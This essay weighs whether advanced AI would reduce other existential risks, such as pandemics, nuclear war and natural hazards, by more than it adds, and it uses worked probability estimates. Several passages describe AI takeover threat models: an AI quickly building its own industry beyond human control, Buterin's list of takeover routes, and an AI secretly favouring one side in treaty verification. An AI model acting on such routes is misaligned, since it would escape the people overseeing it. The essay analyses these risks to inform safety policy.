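In the two-disaster example, the second threat has two opposing effects on the value of averting the first. The second disaster leaves people with less to lose, because halving a smaller income takes away a smaller amount, but it also makes each unit of lost income matter more. Under the degrees of risk aversion that economists usually assume, the latter effect is stronger, so averting the first disaster becomes more valuable. If people are less risk-averse, so that losing a given percentage of income hurts equally at every income level, the two effects cancel and each project can again be judged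 by itself.

Many catastrophes do most of their damage by killing people. The influenza pandemic of 1918–19 killed 4 to 5% of the population of Europe and the United States but barely changed the consumption of survivors. To account for such deaths, *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2020) converts them into an equivalent loss of consumption using the value of a statistical life, which economists estimate from the money people accept or give up for small changes in their risk of dying. At a typical value of seven times lifetime consumption, a pandemic that kills 5% of people does as much harm as cutting everyone's consumption by 21 to 26%.

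Background danger also raises the value of saving lives in this model. If pandemics arrive every 50 years on average and kill about 4% of people, preventing them is worth roughly 10% of consumption every year. About two-fifths of that value comes from the background threat of economic disasters. Preventing deaths can also compete with preventing poverty. *Averting Catastrophes that Kill* (Pindyck and Martin, 2017) suggests that averting a major pandemic might crowd out a policy against extreme climate change.

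These values become less reliable as the death toll grows. They are inferred from what people would pay to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying. Scaled up to the whole country, they put the lives of all Americans at about $3,000 trillion, nearly four times the present value of the country's output over the next 40 years. Martin and Pindyck accept that this overstates what society would pay, but they find that preventing pandemics is worth at least 4% of consumption even with a much lower value of life.

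Background danger can have the opposite effect when the threat is extinction, because no one survives to be poorer. Removing one extinction risk adds less to humanity's chance of survival when the other extinction risks are high, so a government paying for the protection out of today's budget gets less for its money.

A high background risk is a reason to accept more danger from AI only if AI would reduce that risk. If the worked example also included a 20% chance of extinction from a source that AI can't affect, AI's contribution would fall from 6.4 points to 5.1. But an AI catastrophe would also do a fifth less expected harm, because there would be a one in five chance that humanity would have died out anyway. The added risk multiplies the chance of survival by 0.8 both with and without AI, so it cancels out and the break-even risk stays at 6.5%.

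### Spending on other protections

Shulman and Thornley apply ordinary cost-benefit analysis to a set of measures the US government could take against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They project that the set would cost less than $400 billion over a decade, and they judge that it would cut the risk of a global catastrophe (one that kills at least five billion people) by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. The benefit is $646 billion if each life is valued at $7 million, the low end of the range used by the US Department of Transportation, and the total is discounted at 7% a year for ten years.

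Those are deliberately cautious assumptions. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 points is more likely, which makes the benefits over five times the costs. If we also use the Department's main figure of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are over twenty times the costs. The result depends heavily on the size of the risk reduction, and they support the cautious figure mainly by arguing that it requires the measures to prevent a catastrophe in only one of every thousand worlds like ours.

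These ratios are averages for the whole group of measures. A $400 billion programme worth $646 billion could include a $100 billion part worth only $50 billion. Shulman and Thornley observe that the best measures must have better ratios than the group, which implies that the worst must have lower ones. Over 90% of their itemised costs, which total about $320 billion, is for biological defence. Nuclear measures and AI safety account for up to $10 billion each.

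Shulman and Thornley do check the pandemic measures separately. By one estimate, COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, so cutting the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year. The measures would cost less than that, and Shulman and Thornley expect them to reduce the chance by more. This is closer to a marginal test, but it still treats a network for detecting pathogens, stocks of protective equipment and prototype vaccines as one purchase. If the network would catch most outbreaks early, the vaccines would add less than they would alone.

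*Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) separates average from marginal value more carefully. Resilient foods need little sunlight to produce. Examples are mushrooms, seaweed and protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas. They could keep people alive if smoke from a nuclear war blocked the sun for years. The paper compares spending on planning and research for these foods with spending on AI safety research, by how much each would improve humanity's long-term future.

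In the version of the model that uses a survey of risk researchers, the next dollar spent on resilient foods does 400 times as much good as another dollar of AI safety research. Averaged over $100 million, the ratio is 20, and for the last of those dollars it is six. It falls because the model assumes diminishing returns, and people had spent less than $1 million on preparing such foods when the study appeared. The first ratio is the relevant one for a donor with $10,000, while the last is relevant to someone deciding whether to continue beyond $100 million. Using the average for that second decision would overrate resilient foods more than threefold.

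A second version, using Sandberg's estimates, gives about 100, 10 and 3 or 4. The inputs differ more than the results. Survey respondents thought on average that a full-scale nuclear war would destroy 42% of humanity's long-term potential, whereas Sandberg's average was 7%. Only eight of the 32 researchers who received the survey answered, and four of those eight were affiliated with the organisation that ran it, which works on resilient foods. Denkenberger and colleagues acknowledge that this probably favours the foods. They estimate that even the hundred-millionth dollar spent on the foods has about an 85% chance of doing more good than AI safety research in the first version and 93% in the second, before allowing for errors in the models themselves.

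This study treats AI as a danger to reduce. Comparing resilient foods with AI as a protection would require a separate analysis, but the model includes one connection between them. Denkenberger and colleagues count the benefits of resilient foods over a shorter period than those of AI safety, partly because advanced AI would either destroy humanity or bring much better technology for surviving a failure of agriculture. In both cases, preparations made today would stop mattering. The value of the foods therefore depends on when advanced AI arrives. How much protection AI adds also depends on whether people already have the foods.

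### Comparing AI with its alternatives

These figures measure different outcomes, so none of them can be compared directly with a figure for AI. Shulman and Thornley count American lives lost in catastrophes that kill at least five billion people, Denkenberger and colleagues count lost long-term potential, and Martin and Pindyck count consumption. If a pandemic killed six billion people and humanity then recovered, it would weigh heavily in the first measure and much less in the second. A fair comparison would use one outcome, such as the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe this century, and would count everyone's survival even if only one government paid.

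A fair comparison would also need the same starting point and the same dates for every option. Comparing a mature AI of 2050 with the vaccines of 2026 credits AI with 24 years of progress but ignores how much vaccines would improve over the same period. The comparison should also count the side effects of each option, including the risk from AI itself. Denkenberger and colleagues, for example, reduce their estimate of the benefit of backup foods by up to a few per cent on average, because a reliable supply might make governments less careful about nuclear weapons.

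As before, we also have to compare combinations of protections, now with AI's own risk included. Suppose vaccines, disease surveillance and arms control could halve the 8% engineered risk in the worked example, that there is no dispersal, and that AI's own risk is 4%. Humanity's chance of survival is then:

- 92.0% with neither,
- 94.5% with AI alone,
- 96.0% with the other measures alone,
- 95.2% with both.

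Compared with doing nothing, building advanced AI raises the chance of survival by 2.5 percentage points. If the other measures are in place, it lowers the chance by 0.8 points, because they reduce its break-even risk to 3.2%. The measures themselves add four points if nobody builds advanced AI but only 0.8 if somebody does, so a government deciding how much to spend on them needs a forecast of whether it will be built, even if the government has no say in that.

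## What advanced AI could add that other tools cannot

The worked example assumed that AI would remove 80% of the risk left by the other protections. The main reason to expect such a high figure is that AI is a general tool. Vaccines and treaties each protect against only some risks, but the better thinking AI could provide might also help against asteroids, volcanoes and dangers that nobody has imagined yet.

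### One tool for every danger

Bostrom (2003) made an early version of this case in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that a superintelligence would speed up progress in every other field because it would be better at research than any person. Bostrom expected it to develop almost any already foreseeable technology, including cures for all disease and weapons that could probably disarm a nuclear power safely. It would also be better at working out which policies lead to which results. Bostrom found it hard to think of any problem that a superintelligence could not solve or at least help solve.

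The paper's main example of a danger is advanced nanotechnology, which would build things molecule by molecule and might be used in war or terrorism. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive both it and the later arrival of superintelligence. But if superintelligence comes first and goes well, it can help with the dangers of nanotechnology. Bostrom assumed that somebody would probably build superintelligence eventually, so humanity would face AI's own risk in either order. He therefore thought it best to build it "with great care, as soon as possible".

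Those two instructions can conflict. Suppose nanotechnology and superintelligence each carry a 10% risk, and a successful superintelligence would remove 80% of the risk from nanotechnology. Humanity's chance of surviving both is 81% if nanotechnology comes first and about 88% if superintelligence does. But if rushing to build superintelligence first raises its own risk from 10% to more than about 17%, the chance of surviving both falls below 81%.

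Yudkowsky (2008) also wanted AI to come first, provided that it was "Friendly", or reliably acted for humanity's good. Friendly AI should help people handle nanotechnology, whereas nanotechnology would supply enormous computers that make AI easier to build but no easier to make safe. He also warned against imagining AI's benefits too narrowly. A sufficiently capable system might find out how to reprogram living cells, which would lead to a cure for diabetes as well as the cure for cancer that people hope for. An AI used for general protection might likewise remove the common source of several dangers instead of dealing with them one by one.

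Hopes that advanced AI could protect humanity often rest on an idea that the mathematician I. J. Good proposed in 1965. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, describes Good's idea that machines clever enough to improve themselves would do so repeatedly and leave human intelligence far behind. Such an AI might protect humanity better than any other tool, but people fear it because of this same self-improvement.

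Making people smarter would be another general tool, but Yudkowsky doubted that it would come in time. Raising an average person's IQ to 140 gives humanity nothing it could not get by hiring someone already that smart, and going far beyond the present human range would probably require technology that makes AI easier still. He was not confident about this, and Bostrom reports that Yudkowsky and Soares now suggest that a team of genetically engineered geniuses could guide humanity through the transition to superintelligence. If AI is decades away, or if governments delay it for decades, the baseline against which AI is compared should include enhanced humans too.

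The case for a general protector also depends on how great the other dangers are. *Superintelligence 27*, part of an online reading guide to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, reports that Bostrom judged the state risks of a world without advanced AI to be low compared with the transition risk of creating it. The guide raises a reason for doubt, the "Great Filter" hypothesis that some obstacle stops nearly all life from spreading visibly through space. If the obstacle lies ahead of humanity, something destroys most civilisations at about our stage. AI is a poor candidate, because an AI that had destroyed its makers could still spread across the galaxy. The other dangers may therefore be worse than they look. This is weak evidence, since the sky would look just as empty if life hardly ever began. By 2026, as the first section described, Bostrom expected the background danger to grow.

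### An exit from the nuclear age

Some people reach the same conclusion by a more familiar argument. Nuclear war is a state risk, and even a small yearly chance adds up. If the chance is 0.5% a year, humanity has about a 61% chance of getting through a century without a nuclear war and a 37% chance of getting through two. Nuclear weapons also make other crises more dangerous, because a financial or ecological crisis that threatens nobody's survival can still lead to a war. On this view, humanity has been lucky to avoid nuclear war since 1945 and needs a way to end the danger.

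The risk of war between major powers could fall gradually without AI. Wealth now comes more from skill and technology than from land, so countries gain less from conquest than they used to, and trade gives them reasons to stay at peace. For about 25 years after the Cold War, this seemed to be working. Then Russia invaded Ukraine, and Russia and China each concentrated power in one leader. Advocates of AI argue that such progress is too easy to reverse. They say a superhuman AI could predict the results of policies better than any government and would have no national loyalties, so rival states might accept settlements from it that they would never accept from each other. Some advocates conclude that speeding up AI is prudent.

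The argument is right that nuclear danger accumulates and that good relations can collapse within a decade. Its weakest step is relying on a neutral AI. A company or government would have to build the system, probably in the United States or China, and the other country would have good reason to doubt its impartiality. Other technologies could also reduce the danger. Better missile defences might stop some warheads, and synthetic food might keep people alive through a nuclear winter.

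A superintelligence might end the nuclear age, but the race to build it could start a nuclear war, so the years just before it arrived could be unusually dangerous. If a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power, as Bostrom suggested in 2003, any nuclear power that saw a rival close to building one would have a reason to act first. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, warn that destabilising advances in AI could raise the odds of conflict between great powers. They describe a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states threaten to sabotage any rival's attempt to dominate through AI.

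### Detecting and preventing a threat

General intelligence can help against a pandemic or a missile only through particular steps, and the alternatives to AI differ at each one.

AI could help detect threats by searching far more data than people can read. It might notice an unfamiliar virus in genetic sequences from sewage, or recognise that two harmless-looking discoveries would make a weapon if combined. Forethought puts particular weight on forecasts of new technologies and their strategic effects, since people cope better with dangers they see coming. Doctors, laboratories, telescopes and intelligence agencies already do much of this work. For familiar threats, the limit is often the instruments, since no AI can find a virus in a city where nobody takes samples. More capable AI would probably add most where the data exist but nobody knows what to look for.

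People also have to judge correctly whether to believe a warning. In September 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov received a satellite warning of American missiles and correctly judged it to be false. An AI that gave earlier warnings but more false ones could make nuclear war more likely. Forethought suggests that rival parties might come to trust the same forecasting system if it had a strong general track record. Such a record takes time to build, and accuracy on ordinary questions is limited evidence of how well the system would perform in its first nuclear crisis.

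AI could help prevent threats by keeping dangerous materials and knowledge from people who would misuse them. Besides the screening of orders for synthetic viruses, Forethought describes tools for "structured transparency". For example, an AI monitor could check whether anyone in a laboratory was building a weapon and report nothing else about the work there. It would reveal less than a human inspector, who cannot forget what they have seen.

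Ordinary laws can do some of this as well. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, observes that people are quite good at giving up dangerous technologies, even very profitable ones, and mentions asbestos and CFCs. Those bans could tolerate some cheating because one illegal factory does limited damage, but a ban on engineered pathogens might fail if a single group evaded it. Better screening software at most of the world's suppliers would not help if the group could order from one that did no screening. Closing that gap takes laws and enforcement in every country with a supplier, and a government that refuses to pass such laws does not do so for lack of intelligence.

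### Responding and recovering

In the response to Covid-19, testing and manufacturing a vaccine took much longer than designing it. Moderna settled the design of its vaccine two days after scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and American regulators authorised it that December. An AI that designed the same vaccine instantly would have saved two days. To save months, it would have had to shorten the trials or speed up manufacturing, perhaps by predicting side effects or finding a version that more factories could make. Even then, a trial that tests whether a vaccine prevents infection can't finish until some of its volunteers catch the disease. Governments could save some of the same time without advanced AI by paying for spare factories and preparing trials before an outbreak.

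Yudkowsky argued that such limits might not last. A mind that ran a million times faster than a human one would have about 19,000 years of thinking time in a week, and would use it to look for ways around slow human factories. In his scenario, the AI learns to design proteins, has laboratories make them, and within about a week uses them to build molecular machines that work as fast as it thinks. He presented this as an imagined example and said that a smarter mind would probably find a better route.

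If a superintelligence could build its own industry in a week without much human help, factories would delay it only briefly, and no specialised tool could match its response to a pandemic. If it couldn't, even a brilliant vaccine design would have to wait for vials, trial volunteers and delivery lorries. But people would struggle to stop an AI that could build industry that quickly and independently, so the systems offering the greatest protection would also pose the greatest risk themselves.

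Advanced AI is probably least useful for recovery from a global catastrophe. Survivors would need to grow food, restart power stations and make medicines from whatever was left. AI could offer expertise in thousands of trades and plan around shortages. But the largest systems run in data centres, which need electricity, cooling and replacement chips, and the disaster might leave survivors without any of these. A small model on a laptop with a solar panel could survive more kinds of disaster, as could printed manuals and stores of seed. Advanced AI might contribute most before a disaster, for example through research on the resilient foods that Denkenberger and colleagues studied.

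### Helping states to agree

Many of the limits above are political, so advanced AI could achieve much more if it also helped governments cooperate. Forethought points out that negotiators often miss agreements that every side would prefer, especially when time is short, there are many parties, or the parties cannot share information openly. AI tools could compare a huge number of possible agreements, estimate how different coalitions would react to each, and use confidential information without revealing it to the other side. Diplomats, mediators and hotlines do this work now, but much more slowly.

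Better negotiation helps only when there is an agreement both sides would accept. There may be none if two governments want the same territory, or if a leader gains at home from keeping a conflict going. Leaders may also ignore excellent advice from an AI, because people don't automatically hand authority to whatever is best at a task. Nielsen notes that computers play chess much better than people do, yet people still control the game. If the same holds for diplomacy, that is reassuring about the risk from AI itself, but it also limits how much AI could help make peace.

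The tools could also do harm. Forethought warns that some coordination tools might help a small clique take and keep power. People might use tools for making binding commitments to extort others, since a threat is more effective if the person making it cannot back down. Humanity might also bind itself to a permanent choice before it is wise enough to choose well.

### Cheaper weapons

The comparison so far assumes that the dangers stay fixed, but AI could increase them. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that if capable AI hackers and virologists become widespread, rogue actors will find it easier to cause a catastrophe. Yudkowsky expressed a similar worry in a joke based on Moore's law, saying that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every 18 months.

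A large increase in the number of groups able to cause a catastrophe would be hard to offset. Suppose there are 1,000 such groups, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing one in a given year. The yearly risk is about 1%. If easier access to expertise raises the number of groups to 100,000, the yearly risk rises to about 63%. To bring it back to 1%, a defence would have to stop 99% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. These numbers are invented, and most people who could do such damage may have no wish to.

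In the worked example, AI removes 80% of an 8% engineered risk, leaving 1.6%. If AI also doubled the risk to 16% by making weapons cheaper, removing 80% would leave 3.2%, and AI's net contribution would fall from 6.4 percentage points to 4.8. If AI increased the risk fivefold, to 40%, removing 80% would only return it to 8%. The relevant increase is the one advanced AI causes beyond what today's models already make possible.

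Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, objects more broadly that even a well-aligned AI would create new existential threats, because general intelligence always does. It gives its owner powers to change the world that exceed the owner's ability to predict the consequences. Klotz contrasts humans, who took about 290,000 years to develop farming and only another 10,000 to develop nuclear weapons, with horseshoe crabs, which have survived for 450 million years without endangering themselves.

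The comparison relies on a single intelligent species whose history isn't over. Klotz also concedes that an intelligence advanced enough to foresee an asteroid and stop it might do better than any species so far, though such an intelligence is untested. But the objection does identify a problem that alignment alone would not fix, because an AI that faithfully helped every well-meaning scientist would still produce discoveries that other people could misuse.

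### Does attack or defence gain more?

If AI strengthens attackers and defenders equally, the outcome depends on which side already had the advantage. Attackers can choose the time and place and may need only one weakness, while defenders have to cover every weakness. Yudkowsky argued that a defence usually requires more sophisticated technology than the attack. Guns came centuries before bulletproof vests, and people used smallpox as a weapon before there was a vaccine. No shield can yet deflect a nuclear explosion, so countries rely on the threat of retaliation.

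Defenders have advantages too, since they far outnumber people who want to end civilisation and have more money. Developers can also give them access to a new model before its public release, so that they can find and fix weaknesses first. *Why They Disagree* sets out the reasoning of the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who says that countermeasures have followed every technological breakthrough. He expects people to have AI assistants that block manipulation by other AI systems, as spam filters block junk mail, and expects breakthroughs to spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead.

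The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, whom the study compares with LeCun, replies that an existential catastrophe leaves no second chance. This is a serious problem for the argument from history, because countermeasures have often come after the first attacks. That delay is tolerable for computer viruses, but it would be too late to prevent extinction. History is also a biased sample, since nobody would be here to record a case in which the countermeasure came too late. The two researchers agree that extinction would be unacceptable but disagree about how the world works. This is typical of the nearly 7,500 pairs of opposing arguments about existential risk from AI in *Why They Disagree*, which traces about two-thirds of the underlying disagreements to causes or forecasts and only about a ninth to values.

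Advanced AI would probably help defenders more in some fields than in others. In software, a defender can find a flaw, repair it and send the repair to millions of machines overnight. Stronger AI could therefore eventually favour defence, though only after a dangerous period in which attackers exploit systems that nobody has updated. Biology is less favourable to defence, because vaccines, masks and clean air all require physical goods, which cannot reach everyone overnight. With nuclear weapons, a successful defence might itself be dangerous. If AI let one country track a rival's submarines or shoot down most of its missiles, the rival could no longer rely on retaliation and might be tempted to strike early in a crisis.

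Humanity needs an adequate defence in every field where an attack could be fatal. In war, strong defences of one kind can sometimes make up for weak ones of another. When cannons could destroy castles, for example, armies found other ways to defend territory. This works less well for existential risks, since secure computers don't protect anyone from a biological virus.

### Protection without superintelligence

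If AI can advance both dangerous and protective technologies, people could try to develop the protective ones first. Bostrom called this differential technological development: slowing dangerous technologies, especially those that raise existential risk, and speeding up those that reduce it. Yudkowsky observed that a small group can speed up a helpful technology by itself, but slowing a harmful one takes a broad political movement, and stopping it completely tends to require everyone's agreement.

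Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, developed the idea in a 2023 essay under the name "d/acc". The "d" stands for defensive, among other things, and "acc" for acceleration. Nielsen quotes Buterin's complaint that too many plans to save the world give a small group "extreme and opaque power" and hope they use it wisely. Buterin prefers technologies that make it easier for people to protect themselves, and gives Switzerland as an example of how a country that is hard to invade can also be free. He also fears armies of robots, because a dictator who commands them no longer needs the consent of human soldiers.

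Even if it worked perfectly, a general AI protector strong enough to stop every war and laboratory accident could also keep its owners in power forever. A permanent tyranny would itself be an existential catastrophe by the definition in the first section. Many separate protections would carry less of this risk.

Defensive technologies need someone to pay for them. Nielsen points out that safety is often a public good, which markets undersupply because people benefit whether or not they contribute, and that Buterin's essay doesn't specify how to change the incentives. The cryptocurrency news site Bitcoinist reports Buterin's view that an AI might take over by breaking into computers, releasing a terrible disease or turning people against one another. Buterin has since proposed a defence against each. For computers, these defences include secure hardware and formal verification, which is mathematical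 proof that a program does what its designers intended. But Buterin, a leading advocate of defensive technology, doesn't rely on it alone. *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025) also considers legal liability and a worldwide "soft pause" button for industrial-scale computing hardware.

Forethought proposes specific ways to develop protective tools sooner. Researchers could collect the data a tool will need, such as examples of serious mistakes for a system that helps leaders avoid them. They could write tests of how well AI negotiates, because developers tend to improve what they can measure. They could also persuade AI companies and governments to reserve computing power for protective research. Some obstacles have little to do with AI, such as an awkward interface, weak privacy or an institution that isn't ready to adopt the tool. Forethought recommends that around 30% of people working on existential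 risk focus on protective tools now, and suggests that the right share could later exceed half.

Specialised systems can be extremely capable. Bostrom accepted in 2003 that superhuman systems confined to a narrow set of problems might be feasible. In 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the structures of many proteins with great accuracy, which people had once expected to require a much more general intelligence. AlphaFold cannot plan a war or run a company, so it provides some of the scientific benefit with much less of the danger. The boundary between specialised and general systems is blurred, however, because many of the tools Forethought has in mind are general models with special data and software around them. A better negotiation tool may need a better general model, which will also be better at other tasks.

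### What might need more capable systems

The strongest objection to relying on specialised AI is that some problems, possibly including treaty verification, may be too hard for it. Inspectors and satellites can count missile silos, but a small biological weapons laboratory looks like any other biological laboratory, and its staff may use AI to hide their work. A more capable system might find such a laboratory by connecting a purchase in one country with a recruitment in another and unusual electricity use in a third.

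Verifying a treaty requires reliability and access at least as much as intelligence. Advanced AI could help only if someone gave it the records. Governments would also have to trust it, which might get harder as the system became more capable, since its own engineers might be unable to tell whether it secretly favoured one side. A simple device that measures one thing, and that both countries can take apart, may work better than a highly capable system that nobody understands. Forethought suggests giving AI the power to enforce some treaty terms, but only if the systems are "sufficiently robust".

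Stopping every small group is harder. Yudkowsky noted that a strategy that relies on most people behaving well can work only if no single defector can cause a global disaster. If a few people with ordinary equipment could cause one, humanity would need either extremely thorough monitoring or defences that work against attacks nobody has seen before. Thorough monitoring by humans would take an enormous police force. Today's kind of AI could do much of that work, but the monitoring would seriously restrict freedom. Inventing a defence against an unfamiliar weapon in the few weeks before it spreads everywhere is much more likely to require far more advanced AI.

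Yudkowsky made a related argument about AI systems that people deliberately keep below some level of ability. He argued that if these systems can neither defeat a more powerful AI nor prevent its creation, they make no difference in the end, because someone will eventually build a superintelligence. This is a good reason to doubt that limited AI can protect humanity from an unlimited one, but people have other ways to prevent one from appearing, such as an agreement that restricts the chips needed to train it. In any case, protection from other people's AI only offsets a risk that AI itself creates.

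### Where advanced AI has the most room to help

Advanced AI could add very little protection against natural risks, because they are small and tools such as asteroid surveys already address some of them. It could add more against familiar kinds of pandemic, but ordinary public health and specialised AI could provide much of that protection, and the need for factories and trials would limit what a superintelligence could add quickly. Nuclear war is a large danger, but it leaves few technical problems for AI to solve. Advanced AI would greatly reduce that danger only if it changed what governments were willing to accept, and the competition to build it might increase the danger in the meantime.

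Advanced AI could add the most protection against dangers that nobody has identified, and against known ones, such as new engineered pathogens, where a small group could act faster than people could invent a defence. Suppose that unidentified dangers account for 2 points of the 8% engineered risk. If ordinary measures and specialised tools remove 80% of the other 6 points and none of these 2, then 3.2 points remain. An advanced AI that removed 80% of the remainder would contribute about 2.6 points, including 1.6 from the unidentified dangers. Those dangers would make up a quarter of the original risk but more than 60% of the AI's contribution.

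No one can measure how large that quarter really is. Stored food, clean indoor air and self-sufficient communities would also help in many disasters whose causes nobody had predicted. The case for advanced AI is strongest for a new threat that those measures can't handle and that leaves enough time to use a better idea.

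## Natural risks: the historical record and the protection already in place

Humans have existed for about 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries, and for nearly all of that time they had no protection against asteroids or supervolcanoes. If natural disasters had a 1% chance of wiping out humanity each century, the chance of surviving this long would be about 1 in 540 million. At 0.1% a century it would be 14%, and at 0.01% it would be 82%. The worked example uses Toby Ord's estimate of natural risk. In AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020), Ord argues from this record that the risk can't be as high as 1% a century.

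### What survival implies about the risk

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used the idea to put an upper limit on the total risk of natural extinction, including risks nobody has discovered. They assume a constant yearly extinction rate μ, which fits the fossil record of many groups of species fairly well. The chance of surviving for t years is then e^(−μt). This is also the likelihood of μ, which measures how well that rate accounts for humanity's survival so far.

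If humanity has existed for 200,000 years, its chance of surviving this long would be one in ten at an extinction rate of 1 in 87,000 a year, and roughly one in a million at 1 in 14,000. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore conclude with modest confidence that the true rate is below 1 in 87,000, and with near certainty that it is below 1 in 14,000. Counting from an earlier date lowers both limits.

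| Start of the record | Years survived | Yearly limit, modest confidence | Same limit per century | Yearly limit, near certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest clearly modern humans | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 0.12% | 1 in 14,000 |
| Older fossils from Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 0.07% | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 0.04% | 1 in 42,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 0.012% | 1 in 140,000 |

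The last row is based on the survival of a whole lineage, most of whose branches died out, so the first row is the safer guide to the prospects of a single species. "One chance in ten" is the chance that humanity would have survived this long at the given extinction rate. It doesn't mean there is a 90% chance that the true rate is lower, which would also depend on which rates seemed plausible beforehand.

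### Survivors can only observe survival

Anyone who estimates natural extinction risk from how long their species has lasted will find that it survived, however dangerous its past was, because members of an extinct species can't make the estimate. If scientists can appear only after a long history, then a long history is little evidence that the risk is low.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues test the objection by modeling the random time at which a species becomes able to study its own past, and counting only the histories in which this happens before extinction. In their simplest model, this ability arises at a constant rate, and the correction is small. Even if the ability would normally take billions of years to arise, the near-certain limit rises by a factor of only 1.2, and the limit of 1 in 87,000 becomes about 1 in 50,000.

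The correction is small because, if extinction risk were high, the species that survived long enough to develop science would usually have done so early. Suppose species like ours last 1,000 years on average and need a million years on average to develop science. Almost all of them die out first. The few that succeed typically do so within about 1,000 years, so their scientists would look back on a history far shorter than our 200,000 years.

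This reasoning fails if science cannot come early. In the most extreme of the four models, science always takes a fixed time τ to arrive, and only the years after τ count as evidence, so the likelihood is e^(−μ(t−τ)). If τ were 195,000 years, we would have just 5,000 years of evidence, and the modest-confidence limit would weaken from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 2,200. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find such models implausible. Anyone who believes them has to accept that humanity may have survived against odds of hundreds of millions to one, but that science arriving early was even less likely. The researchers also point out that people in parts of Africa made art and advanced tools 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

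Early art is rather weak evidence that science could have begun early. Baum (2022), in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, reports that the warm climate of the past 10,000 years may have been crucial for the rise of civilisation, and our species had lived through only one earlier warm period, from about 130,000 to 115,000 years ago. If science needed such a period, it had few chances to begin, and the fixed-time model is more plausible than it looks.

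Other species provide a check that largely avoids the problem, since our ability to do science doesn't depend on how long they lasted. The highest mammal extinction rate that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues collect is 1.8 per million species-years, or about 1 in 560,000 a year for each species. *Homo erectus* lasted over 1.7 million years. The fossil record contains 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, or about one every 30 million years. All of these imply annual rates well below 1 in 87,000.

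### Hazard by hazard

A second way to estimate natural risk is to add up the risks from known hazards. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues list these average intervals between events, which imply the following chances per century.

| Event | Average interval | Chance in a century |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid at least 1 km wide | 500,000 years | 1 in 5,000 |
| Asteroid at least 5 km wide | 6 million years | 1 in 60,000 |
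| Eruption of over 1,000 cubic km | 17,000 to 1.1 million years | 1 in 170 to 1 in 11,000 |
| Flood basalt | 32 million years | 1 in 320,000 |
| Dangerous supernova | 100 million years | 1 in 1 million |
| Dangerous gamma-ray burst | 170 million years | 1 in 1.7 million |

The chance of extinction is lower than the chance of these events, because most of them would leave survivors. The asteroid that struck Mexico 66 million years ago, when the dinosaurs died out, was about ten kilometres wide. A one-kilometre asteroid might not cause a global catastrophe. Impacts that throw up enough dust to severely disrupt photosynthesis happen perhaps once every 15 million years.

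Supervolcanoes erupt far more often than large asteroids strike, though the two estimates of the eruption rate differ by a factor of 65. The best-studied eruption is that of Toba, in Indonesia, about 74,000 years ago. Researchers once thought it had nearly wiped out humanity, and one climate model put the global cooling at 8 to 17°C. More recent modelling finds less than 4°C of cooling in the parts of Africa where people lived, and archaeologists have found that communities in South Africa thrived before and after the eruption. According to *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025), volcanologists doubt that any single eruption could cause human extinction. Flood basalts, lava flows that continue for hundreds of thousands of years, probably contributed to three of the five largest mass extinctions, but they are much rarer than supervolcanic eruptions.

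A nearby stellar explosion could destroy much of the ozone layer. Baum describes it as the only known natural catastrophe that humanity could currently do nothing to survive, because protection would take engineering on an astronomical scale. If superintelligence has a unique role against any natural risk, it is probably against this one, which has a probability of about one in a million per century or less.

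The risk from natural pandemics is harder to assess. Disease contributed to 3.7% of known species extinctions between 1500 and 2008, and epidemics brought by Europeans killed an estimated 90% of the indigenous population of the Americas. To cause human extinction, though, a disease would have to reach nearly everyone on Earth and kill or sterilise almost all of them. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins know of no credible work that describes a plausible way for a natural disease to do this by itself, but they think such a disease could contribute to extinction alongside other disasters.

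### Why the estimates differ so much

Ord's total for natural risk, 1 in 10,000 a century, is close to the tightest of the survival limits. Asteroids account for a hundredth of it, at 1 in a million, and supervolcanoes for nearly all the rest. Ord lists naturally arising pandemics separately, at another 1 in 10,000, because human activity affects them so much. They count as natural under the definition in the first section, and including them doubles the total to 2 in 10,000.

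Other estimates are many orders of magnitude lower. In one, the yearly risk of human extinction is about 2 in 100 trillion from asteroids and comets and 3 in 100 trillion from supervolcanoes. Together, these make the risk roughly 1 in 180 billion per century, about 18 million times lower than Ord's total.

Disagreement about how often disasters happen can't explain such a gap. If a super-eruption happens every 17,000 years, Ord's figure implies that about one in 60 would end humanity or its prospects, while the lower figure implies that fewer than one in a billion would. The survival record doesn't show which figure is right. Humanity has probably lived through about a dozen super-eruptions, which would be very unlikely if each had a one in two chance of ending it, but unsurprising if the chance were one in 60. Estimates of how deadly eruptions are have to come from studying climate, crops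 and how people behave in a famine.

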